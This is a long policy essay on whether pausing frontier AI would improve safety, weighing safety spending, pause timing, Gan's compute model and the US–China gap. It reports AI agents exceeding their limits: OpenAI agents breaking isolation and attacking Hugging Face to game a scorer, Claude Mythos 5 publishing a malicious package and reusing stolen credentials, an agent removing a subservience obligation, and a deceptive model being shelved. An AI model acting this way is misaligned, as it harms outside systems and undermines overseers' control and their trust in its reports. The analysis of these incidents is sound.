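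*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that several of the accord's practices were already in place at the six companies. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had got past this kind of internal control. The outside auditor and the board committee could still be valuable, because they make it harder for executives to ignore bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

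In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord matters to the argument about a pause mostly because the administration has now conceded that frontier models need independent checks during training as well as before release. It still disagrees with supporters of pacing, largely about whether anyone should be able to compel a company to act on the results.

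### Saving political support for later

Some people who take the risk seriously still think 2026 is too early for a pause. They argue that voters and companies may tolerate only one long interruption, so governments should save it for when it would do the most good. The writer Scott Alexander called this a "surgical pause" in a 2023 essay on the pause debate. Bostrom similarly concludes, under many of the assumptions he tests, that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

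Whether it is better to save a pause for later depends on how much more useful it would be then and how likely it is to still be possible. Suppose the public will accept 12 months of pause in total, and a month of pause produces one unit of safety progress now but would produce two in two years' time, because researchers would have better tools and more relevant models to study. Pausing now yields 12 units and pausing later yields 24. If there is a chance *q* that a later pause proves impossible, waiting yields 24 × (1 − *q*) on average, so it is better only if *q* is below 50%.

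Supporters of an immediate pause have good reasons to think that *q* is high. If AI systems take over most of AI research, the right moment to pause could pass before Congress notices. Nobody has a reliable test for the last safe moment. Companies will also have more money and more customers who depend on them, which will make them harder to stop.

A year-long halt that raised prices, eliminated jobs and ended without any visible danger might well make voters less willing to accept another. Support for a pause has grown since the 2023 letter failed to stop anyone, but that failure did the public no economic harm.

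Congress could reduce this problem by passing a law now that would start a pause if models later failed specified tests. Solender notes that major bipartisan laws have become rare and tend to follow crises, such as the infrastructure and semiconductor spending that Congress approved after the COVID pandemic began. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. With a law already in force, legislators would not have to find those votes within weeks when the ideal moment for a pause arrived.

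## Whether low safety spending shows that the systems are unsafe

Safety spending is an input, but safety itself depends on how AI systems behave, especially when something goes wrong, and on how well anyone understands why. People who complain that safety gets too little money usually want others to conclude that the systems are unsafe. Low spending is a fairly weak reason to suspect this, and the events of 2026 provide much better evidence.

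### When a small share is enough

A small share of spending can be enough if effective safety methods are cheap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine AI agents a problem in AI safety and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 14 seconds in the third quarter. But the agents had a score to measure their progress, which much safety research lacks.

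Developers can also make a model safer during ordinary training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning made models less likely to misread evidence in their own favour, on a test it had kept out of training. If a company mixes such exercises into a run it would have done anyway, it may record the whole run as capability research, so its safety share would stay the same even though its model had improved. According to OpenAI's safety overview, new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Outsiders can't tell how much of that work would appear in a count of safety compute.

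Devoting a large share of resources to safety doesn't show that a system is safe if those resources go to the wrong problem. A company might use a fifth of its research compute to make a chatbot refuse questions about weapons and learn little about what the same model does as an agent with network access. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but it had never given one a hacking exercise that contained mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution. One of its models did serious harm in that situation. Running the existing tests ten times as often would have raised the share Anthropic spent on safety without revealing the problem.

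Safety research can also succeed without making anyone safer. For example, a team might discover that a model is deceiving people but not know how to stop it. If a company reports spending a large share of its budget on safety, that share may also include capability work, since companies decide what counts as safety.

### How far low spending should change an opinion

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

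Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that 90% of careless developers show low safety spending, and that 60% of careful developers do too, because they use cheap methods or because outsiders see only part of what they do. Among 100 careless and 100 careful developers, 90 careless ones and 60 careful ones would show low spending, so 90 of the 150 low spenders, or 60%, would be careless. Seeing low spending should therefore raise the observer's estimate that a developer is careless only from 50% to 60%.

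In general,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is from a careless developer than from a careful one. For low spending in this example, it is 90/60, or 1.5. Evidence that was five times likelier under carelessness would move the same observer from 50% to about 83%.

| Belief beforehand that the developer is careless | After seeing low spending (ratio 1.5) | After evidence five times likelier under carelessness |
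|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

People will mostly keep trusting or distrusting a developer after they see its safety spending, which may be why the argument about spending shares so rarely changes anyone's mind.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of careful developers show low spending. If only 10% did, the ratio would be 9 and the observer would move from 50% to 90%. Someone who finds low spending damning presumably believes that a careful company would almost always spend a lot and do so visibly. That may be true, but nobody can check it with one published share from one company.

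On the original numbers, high spending would be more informative than low spending. Only 10% of careless developers show it, compared with 40% of careful ones, so seeing it would lower the observer's probability that a developer is careless from 50% to 20%. But a careless developer can make its safety share look high by relabelling other work as safety work. If enough did so that 30% of careless developers showed high spending, the probability would fall only to 43%.

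A careful developer can still have unsafe models if the problems are harder than it realises, so even knowing a company's attitude for certain would not settle whether its systems are unsafe.

### What silence shows

Google, Meta and xAI could presumably publish the share of their resources that goes to safety, but they have not. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why silence can be a bad sign. Suppose four companies give safety 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% of their research compute, and the public assumes that each silent company gives the average share among the silent companies. If all four are silent, the public credits each with 5%, so the companies at 8% and 6% do better by publishing. The public then credits the other two with 3%, so the company at 4% publishes as well. Only the company at 2% has no reason to publish, and the public can infer that its share is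 2%.

The argument assumes that every company knows how much it spends on safety, can prove it, and loses nothing by publishing it. None of these assumptions holds well. A company that has never sorted its computing jobs by purpose doesn't know its figure. A company that does know its figure has no standard definition to prove it against, and would look worse using a strict definition than a company using a loose one.

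Publishing can also help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's study. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful compromise because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Even full publication might not have settled much, because METR thought a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

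Companies have less excuse for withholding incidents than for withholding budgets, because other people may need to know about incidents to protect themselves. But the companies that search hardest for incidents will find the most. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Nine days after the disclosure, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents and encouraged other developers to do the same kind of search. If the public treats every such report as proof of carelessness, other companies will have a reason not to search.

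This matters because most of what the public knows about AI risks still comes from the companies, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under this framework, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". If a company has promised to report certain events and someone outside can check, its silence is stronger evidence that they have not happened.

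### The attack on Hugging Face

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

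The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The usual explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

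The Hugging Face incident is far stronger evidence than a spending figure. OpenAI's barriers failed, and so did the models' own restraint, which should have mattered most once the barriers were gone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research prototype, but the experiments also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

METR's inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions. METR stands by its conclusions,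 and any effect of this worry probably made the report gentler.

OpenAI's next steps illustrate the gap between safety effort and safety outcomes. OpenAI reported that it tightened its alignment standards and security during its two-week halt, and that on 28 August it restarted a large training run it had held back for longer. About a month later, its agents escaped again. OpenAI probably put more effort into safety in those weeks than ever before, and any reasonable measure of its safety spending would have shown an increase.

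### Claude models in real systems

In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner had built hacking exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. Four models then broke into real systems.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was the most worrying. It published a malicious package on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model stopped attacking when it realised its targets were real, but it usually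 carried on in reruns from the same point.

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It had withdrawn that explanation by September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

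The reversal is a reason to be cautious about any company's first account of an incident, even an honest one. It also counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company published a conclusion much less flattering than its earlier one. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a faulty setup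 cannot explain the case.

Some facts also make Anthropic's incidents less alarming. The models were running without the safeguards that protect released versions, and they had been told to hack something. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done or to pursue a goal of their own. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Monitoring might have stopped some of it, but Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

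### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

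Both sides can cite this case. OpenAI had a standard, applied it, and gave up a commercial launch, as a careful developer would. But only weeks after tightening its alignment standards, it had trained a model that was worse than its predecessor in two of the ways that matter most for loss of control. The failed tests are therefore good evidence about the model but much weaker evidence that OpenAI is careless.

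The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had clearly improved at resisting jailbreaks. A developer can therefore get better at stopping customers from misusing its models while its next model becomes less trustworthy when acting on its own. A total for safety spending would combine the two kinds of work, so it would not show the difference.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. One area, existential safety, covers internal monitoring, safety research, and plans for preventing catastrophes such as loss of control.

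| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

None of the three companies that failed overall answered the survey. This is limited evidence that not answering indicates poor safety, because the index also lowers companies' scores for not sharing information. Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, are both Chinese and got almost the same score (0.88 and 0.87 out of a possible 4.3).

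The low marks for existential safety matter more than the ranking. By this panel's standards, even the leading companies have no adequate plan for the danger that most worries supporters of a pause. The reviewers doubted that interpretability and reading models' reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". They also considered public commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and a different panel might have graded more generously, but only a much more generous panel would have given a good mark instead of a D+.

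The index mostly grades what companies do to make their models safe, so it too is closer to measuring an input than an outcome. Its evidence collection ended on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had the highest marks for assessing risk and Anthropic led in the other five areas, and these two companies went on to have the best-documented failures of the summer.

The grades still have some value. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when they misbehave, and both companies have published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong. A company with an F might have had similar incidents and never looked for them. Still, good marks for safety practices did not mean that the models would behave safely.

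### Whether current safety work is adequate

How bad the incidents look depends on what they are compared with. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about, which took place over seven runs. That is a very low rate, about one run for every 69 million transcripts, but very few of those transcripts can have involved a model with both a reason to break into a real system and the means to do it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

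The 80% figure is more useful for judging whether the model is trustworthy, while the tiny rate is more useful for judging how often it has caused trouble so far. That rate could rise quickly without any change in the model, as people give agents longer tasks and more access.

It is unclear whether more money would have prevented these failures. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if its partner's exercises had been offline as intended. Checking an internet connection costs almost nothing and uses practically no compute, so a company could fix that problem without visibly changing its safety share. The models' behaviour is harder to fix. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and did not find one, so there was no known fix that it had declined to fund.

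The trend is also unclear. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement in a few months, though Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently when the setting really is a simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was a change for the worse. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, since similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry. The evidence supports him, because models from companies with different training methods ignored the limits of their tasks.

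People who have seen unreleased models are worried too. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether future models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Most of these people have better information than an outsider who has only a spending figure, but readers can't tell how typical they are of their colleagues. In response to the same reporting, Senator Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Senator Sanders asked for an immediate pause.

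Safety work in 2026 was therefore inadequate in at least one important respect, because developers could not rely on their most capable agents to respect limits once the surrounding barriers had failed. The damage was small, and these incidents don't establish that a more capable model would cause a catastrophe. They also don't show how much of the problem researchers could solve with more compute, people or time.

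## Whether a pause would produce more safety

Dario Amodei's main objection to a pause in 2023 was the question "what would you do with the extra time?" His answer now is to spend an extra year or two on alignment research with today's models. Whether a pause would make AI safer depends on how productive that research is, what companies do with the compute they stop using for training, and how quickly capabilities catch up afterwards.

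### What researchers could do with the time

The incidents of 2026 left problems that researchers could work on without a new model. Researchers could spend months looking for the root cause of the recklessness in Anthropic's models, or studying the earlier training incidents that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

A pause could allow time for more than alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Better risk evaluation would be valuable even if alignment remained just as hard, because it would give governments a sounder basis for deciding when to end a pause.

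After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman suggested another use for a slowdown. Axios quoted him as saying that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". Banks and hospitals, for example, could fix the weaknesses that current models can find. This would not require a breakthrough in alignment, but it would mostly protect people against models about as capable as today's.

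Engineers can often fix a known security hole within weeks, but nobody can schedule when researchers will discover how to align superintelligence. Lifland does not think they are only a year or two from knowing "with high confidence" how to do that, even if AI speeds up their work, so he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei's claim in September was more modest, since a year of research that cut a 20% risk to 10%, for example, would greatly reduce it without making it small. In November he hoped to make the risks very small, which is much harder to do in a year or two.

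### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. Researchers studying the models of 2023 could not have watched 1,200 agents find a way to communicate and organise an attack. If governments had stopped all progress then, safety researchers might still be preparing for the wrong problems. This is a good argument against halting AI progress indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a one-year pause now, when researchers cannot yet explain or prevent the failures they have already seen.

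Stronger models can also do more of the safety research. In Anthropic's April experiment, nine AI agents closed far more of a performance gap than two human researchers did. A pause would delay models that are better at this research, but companies could use the freed chips to run many more copies of their current models.

Alignment researchers often retrain a model to see whether a method works, so a ban on all training would stop some of their experiments. A ban only on training above a compute threshold would allow small experiments, but lawmakers would have to decide whether retraining an existing frontier model counted as training above the threshold.

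### A model of one frontier company

The economist Li Gan has worked through these trade-offs mathematically. In a paper on allocating compute, Gan examines who should give up chips for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses nearly the same equations to compare pauses and other limits.

Both papers cover the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses top human experts at practically all mental work. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over that period, which takes 18 months at full speed. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in June 2026, so the leading companies may be fairly close to the start of the period.

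At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research is

pace = *φ*(*F*) × √(compute used for capability research),

where *φ*(*F*) is how productive a model of capability *F* is as a researcher. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold over the period as better models do better research. Progress therefore starts slowly and ends very fast: the company needs about 15 months to get halfway and 3 months to do the rest.

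Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous. At the usual 5% share, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because people can learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, *s*, so

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%).

If safety research's share of compute rose from 5% to 55%, researchers would have eleven times the compute but learn only 2.16 times as fast. If that share fell to zero, they would still learn at half the usual speed.

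The danger in a given month is

danger = (state risk + step risk × pace) × *e*^(−*S*).

As before, state risk builds up over time, and step risk comes with each advance. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of control, is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Enough knowledge to halve the danger throughout would cut *H* to 0.69 and the probability to 50%.

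Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new model arrives, but it also exposes people to the state risk of each model for longer.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, and he says they are not estimates. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them.

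The most important input is how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40% if compute stopped growing during the pause. The 40% was the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

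Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well and that a pause would help a great deal. If these assumptions hold, his results are useful for comparing ways to use a pause, but they cannot show that the assumptions are true.

### More safety without a slowdown

A company in this scenario could cut the risk substantially without pausing. If it shifted compute from customers to safety research, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% throughout, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%. If it did most of the extra safety research early, the probability would fall to 51%. Capability research would keep its 50% share in both cases, so no model would be delayed.

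The early plan starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway. Knowledge gained early protects people from almost all of the later danger. Customers also lose less early on, because the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful. Over the 18 months, they lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received.

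If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe of this general kind, although they did not cover Gan's scenario. If the initial probability is 10%, his plan cuts it to 5.3%. The proportional benefit is similar across this range because Gan assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the danger in each case.

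These results support requiring more safety research rather than stopping training. If customers give up this much service, letting the company slow capability research as well reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. But a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be intolerable, and slowing down helps more when society is willing to give up more services.

The case for taking compute from customers also depends on how much they already get. When capability research has a very large share of compute, giving up a little of it causes less delay. The 73% figure from Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggests this is the case at Anthropic, so Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research, which would slow progress somewhat.

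### Where a pause sends the compute

In this scenario, a pause frees half of the company's compute, and the benefit depends heavily on how the company uses it. If all the freed compute goes to safety research for a year, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 20%. If the company instead uses all its chips to serve customers, including those it normally uses for safety, researchers learn at half the usual speed and the probability falls only to about 63%.

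The table gives the probability of catastrophe under different assumptions about safety research. Gan adjusts the danger in each row so that development at full speed always carries a 75% risk, and he starts each pause at the best time. The last column shows the risk from moving compute from customers to safety without slowing capability research. This takes more compute from customers than the plan that left a 51% risk.

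| Assumption about safety research | Year's pause, freed compute to safety | Year's pause, all compute to customers | No slowdown, more safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 20% | 63% | 46% |
| Half as productive | 40% | 67% | 60% |
| A quarter as productive | 54% | 69% | 68% |
| Half of the knowledge is lost as models advance | 33% | 66% | 54% |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 26% | 63% | 47% |

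In every row, a pause that sends all compute to customers leaves more risk than continuing development with more safety research. The gap is 17 percentage points in Gan's baseline but only 1 point when safety research is a quarter as productive. A pause that sends the freed compute to safety research leaves less risk than either. A ban on training alone might therefore achieve little, because a company would be tempted to use its idle chips to serve paying customers. Supporters of a pause would do well to combine it with a minimum for safety research, like the compute floors the AI Futures Project proposes.

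The 20% figure may overstate how fast a company could change. Safety research would get eleven times its usual share of compute almost immediately, and the company would need enough people and good ideas to use it. Gan allows for diminishing returns, but not for the months that new staff might need to become useful. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical employees into safety and related work would help with staffing, even though it adds no compute.

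### How long would be enough

Gan's equations also show why people disagree about whether safety needs a year or a decade. He considers limiting the combined danger from three frontier companies to roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe a month. With no safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve that danger 5.8 times to meet the limit.

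If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the whole job would take about 17 months. At half that productivity it would take almost 3 years, at a quarter nearly 6, and at a tenth about 14. Amodei's "year or two" is plausible at Gan's value, and Lifland's "many years" is plausible at a quarter of that value or less. People who agree about everything else could still disagree about the length of a pause because they assume different levels of productivity.

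A 5% monthly risk is also a very lenient limit. Cutting it to 0.5% would take about ten extra months at Gan's productivity, or more than three extra years at a quarter of that productivity. All these times are minimums, because a company also needs compute to develop and run its models.

### Whether to wait for better models to study

Gan also tests the argument that researchers should wait for stronger models. He supposes that a company can pause once for 12 months and give the freed compute to safety research, then looks for the best time to start. After the pause, the company resumes at the pace it would have had without one.

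Under his usual assumptions, the best time to start the pause is the very beginning, even if stronger models gradually make safety research three times as productive. If productivity stays constant but half of what researchers learn stops being useful by the end, waiting about two months is best, but the gain is negligible. Waiting is clearly worthwhile only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn also stops being useful. The best start is then month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately.

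Safety knowledge is more useful when gained early because it protects people at every later step. A very late pause can increase the risk. If safety research continues only at its usual share, an extra month of delay stops being worthwhile around month 16 of 18, because keeping the current model in use for another month then adds more danger than the research removes.

This is a reason not to save a pause for the last moment, which some advocates of a short, well-timed pause suggest doing. But Nick Bostrom would pause before fully deploying superintelligence, and keeping the model out of general use should reduce the danger of waiting.

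Gan's test also assumes that productivity rises smoothly. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria implies a more abrupt rise, with research almost useless until models reach a certain level. Anyone who expects another jump like that soon has a better reason to wait, but researchers would probably recognise the jump only after it had happened.

### Catching up after a pause

Companies could resume capability research at a faster pace after a pause if their compute kept growing. If compute doubles every six months, they will have four times as much after a 12-month pause. The pace of research follows the square root of compute, so it would double. In Gan's scenario, the company then does work that would have taken 18 months in about 11, so the 12-month pause delays the final model by only 5.2 months.

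The table applies his formula to pauses of different lengths at the start of the period.

| Length of pause | Compute when research resumes | Speed when research resumes | Delay of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times | 21.6 months |

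Doubling compute every six months is fast, though Anthropic's spending grew at about that pace between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year. At that rate, research would resume about 1.7 times as fast after a one-year pause.

A pause that lets companies keep adding chips gives researchers more time with today's models and less time with the much stronger ones that follow. That is a serious drawback if the stronger models bring new problems. Advocates and critics of a pause often call the accumulated compute an overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that this overhang could make progress very fast once an international agreement ended.

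In Gan's model, catching up can reduce the risk. Even if safety researchers learn nothing, a year's pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company later spends less time operating its most dangerous models. Starting the same pause after about month 13 increases the risk.

The safety benefit of a pause depends on a capability advance being equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Fast progress leaves less time to test each model, and even after a short halt in 2026, OpenAI misjudged whether it was safe to restart. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, rapid catch-up after a pause could undo much of what the pause achieved.

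Congress could limit this effect by freezing the supply of chips along with training. The pause Elissa Slotkin has called for, on both frontier models and new data centres, would do this better than a pause on training alone, provided that companies could not put newer chips into existing buildings. But customers would also get less computing power, and electricity bills or local opposition might determine how long the freeze lasted.

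Another option is to let companies keep adding compute but limit capability research after the pause. Once total compute has quadrupled, a company can match its old pace with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start leaves a 15% risk if research restarts under this limit, compared with about 20% if it returns to its full share. The spare compute could go to customers or to more safety research.

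Growing compute would also make cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that the longer an agreed pause had lasted, the faster a country secretly breaking it could catch up with the frozen frontier.

Compute might grow more slowly than Gan assumes, because a pause could frighten investors. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of weak investment, and that restarting would be hard. An AI winter would weaken the catch-up effect but make a temporary pause last much longer than intended. It seems less likely if the pause lasts one year and companies can still serve customers. Anthropic buys most of its compute under commitments lasting several years, and demand has usually exceeded what it can supply.

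### Why a six-week delay postpones so little

A narrow pause may slow capabilities only a little. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

The estimate is low because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep looking for better training methods, running smaller experiments and improving existing models after pretraining. When the big run starts in January, Anthropic can use what they have learned since November. The resulting model will arrive later than planned but may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

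Amodei expects this research to recover only part of the lost time, which sounds quite different from Lifland's estimate. Amodei may have been thinking of Anthropic's next model, whereas Lifland estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive. This could explain part of the difference.

A wait before using each new model for research would slow progress more, because researchers would repeatedly have to work without their best AI assistant. Lifland estimates that applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a federal law, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

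Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers can carry on with a model that is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent support for Lifland's figures.

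OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on pretraining based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would help but favors other ways of slowing progress. Even if every company observed the limit, developers could still improve their models after pretraining, and they could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

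The figure of 2 to 3 days measures how much Anthropic's delay slows capabilities, so it is of little use for estimating how much safety the delay produces. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the time is mainly for improving alignment and the security of the next model's weights. Six weeks could be enough to make the weights considerably harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

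## Whether rivals would keep going, and whether a pause can be checked

A pause that made American AI safer could still leave the world in more danger if Chinese developers carried on and took the lead. The seriousness of that danger depends first on how far behind they are.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

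In July the gap between US and Chinese models appeared to shrink. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of programming. In a broader ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A 3% difference can still mean a lag of several months. If the best models' scores rise by 0.4% a month, a model that scores 3% lower is more than seven months behind.

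New American restrictions may be widening the gap. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new Commerce Department rule and a clampdown by American developers on methods that Chinese companies have long relied on. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

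An American lead of six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026. This estimate covers only released models, and developers in either country may have stronger ones that outsiders have not tested.

### How long the United States could stop alone

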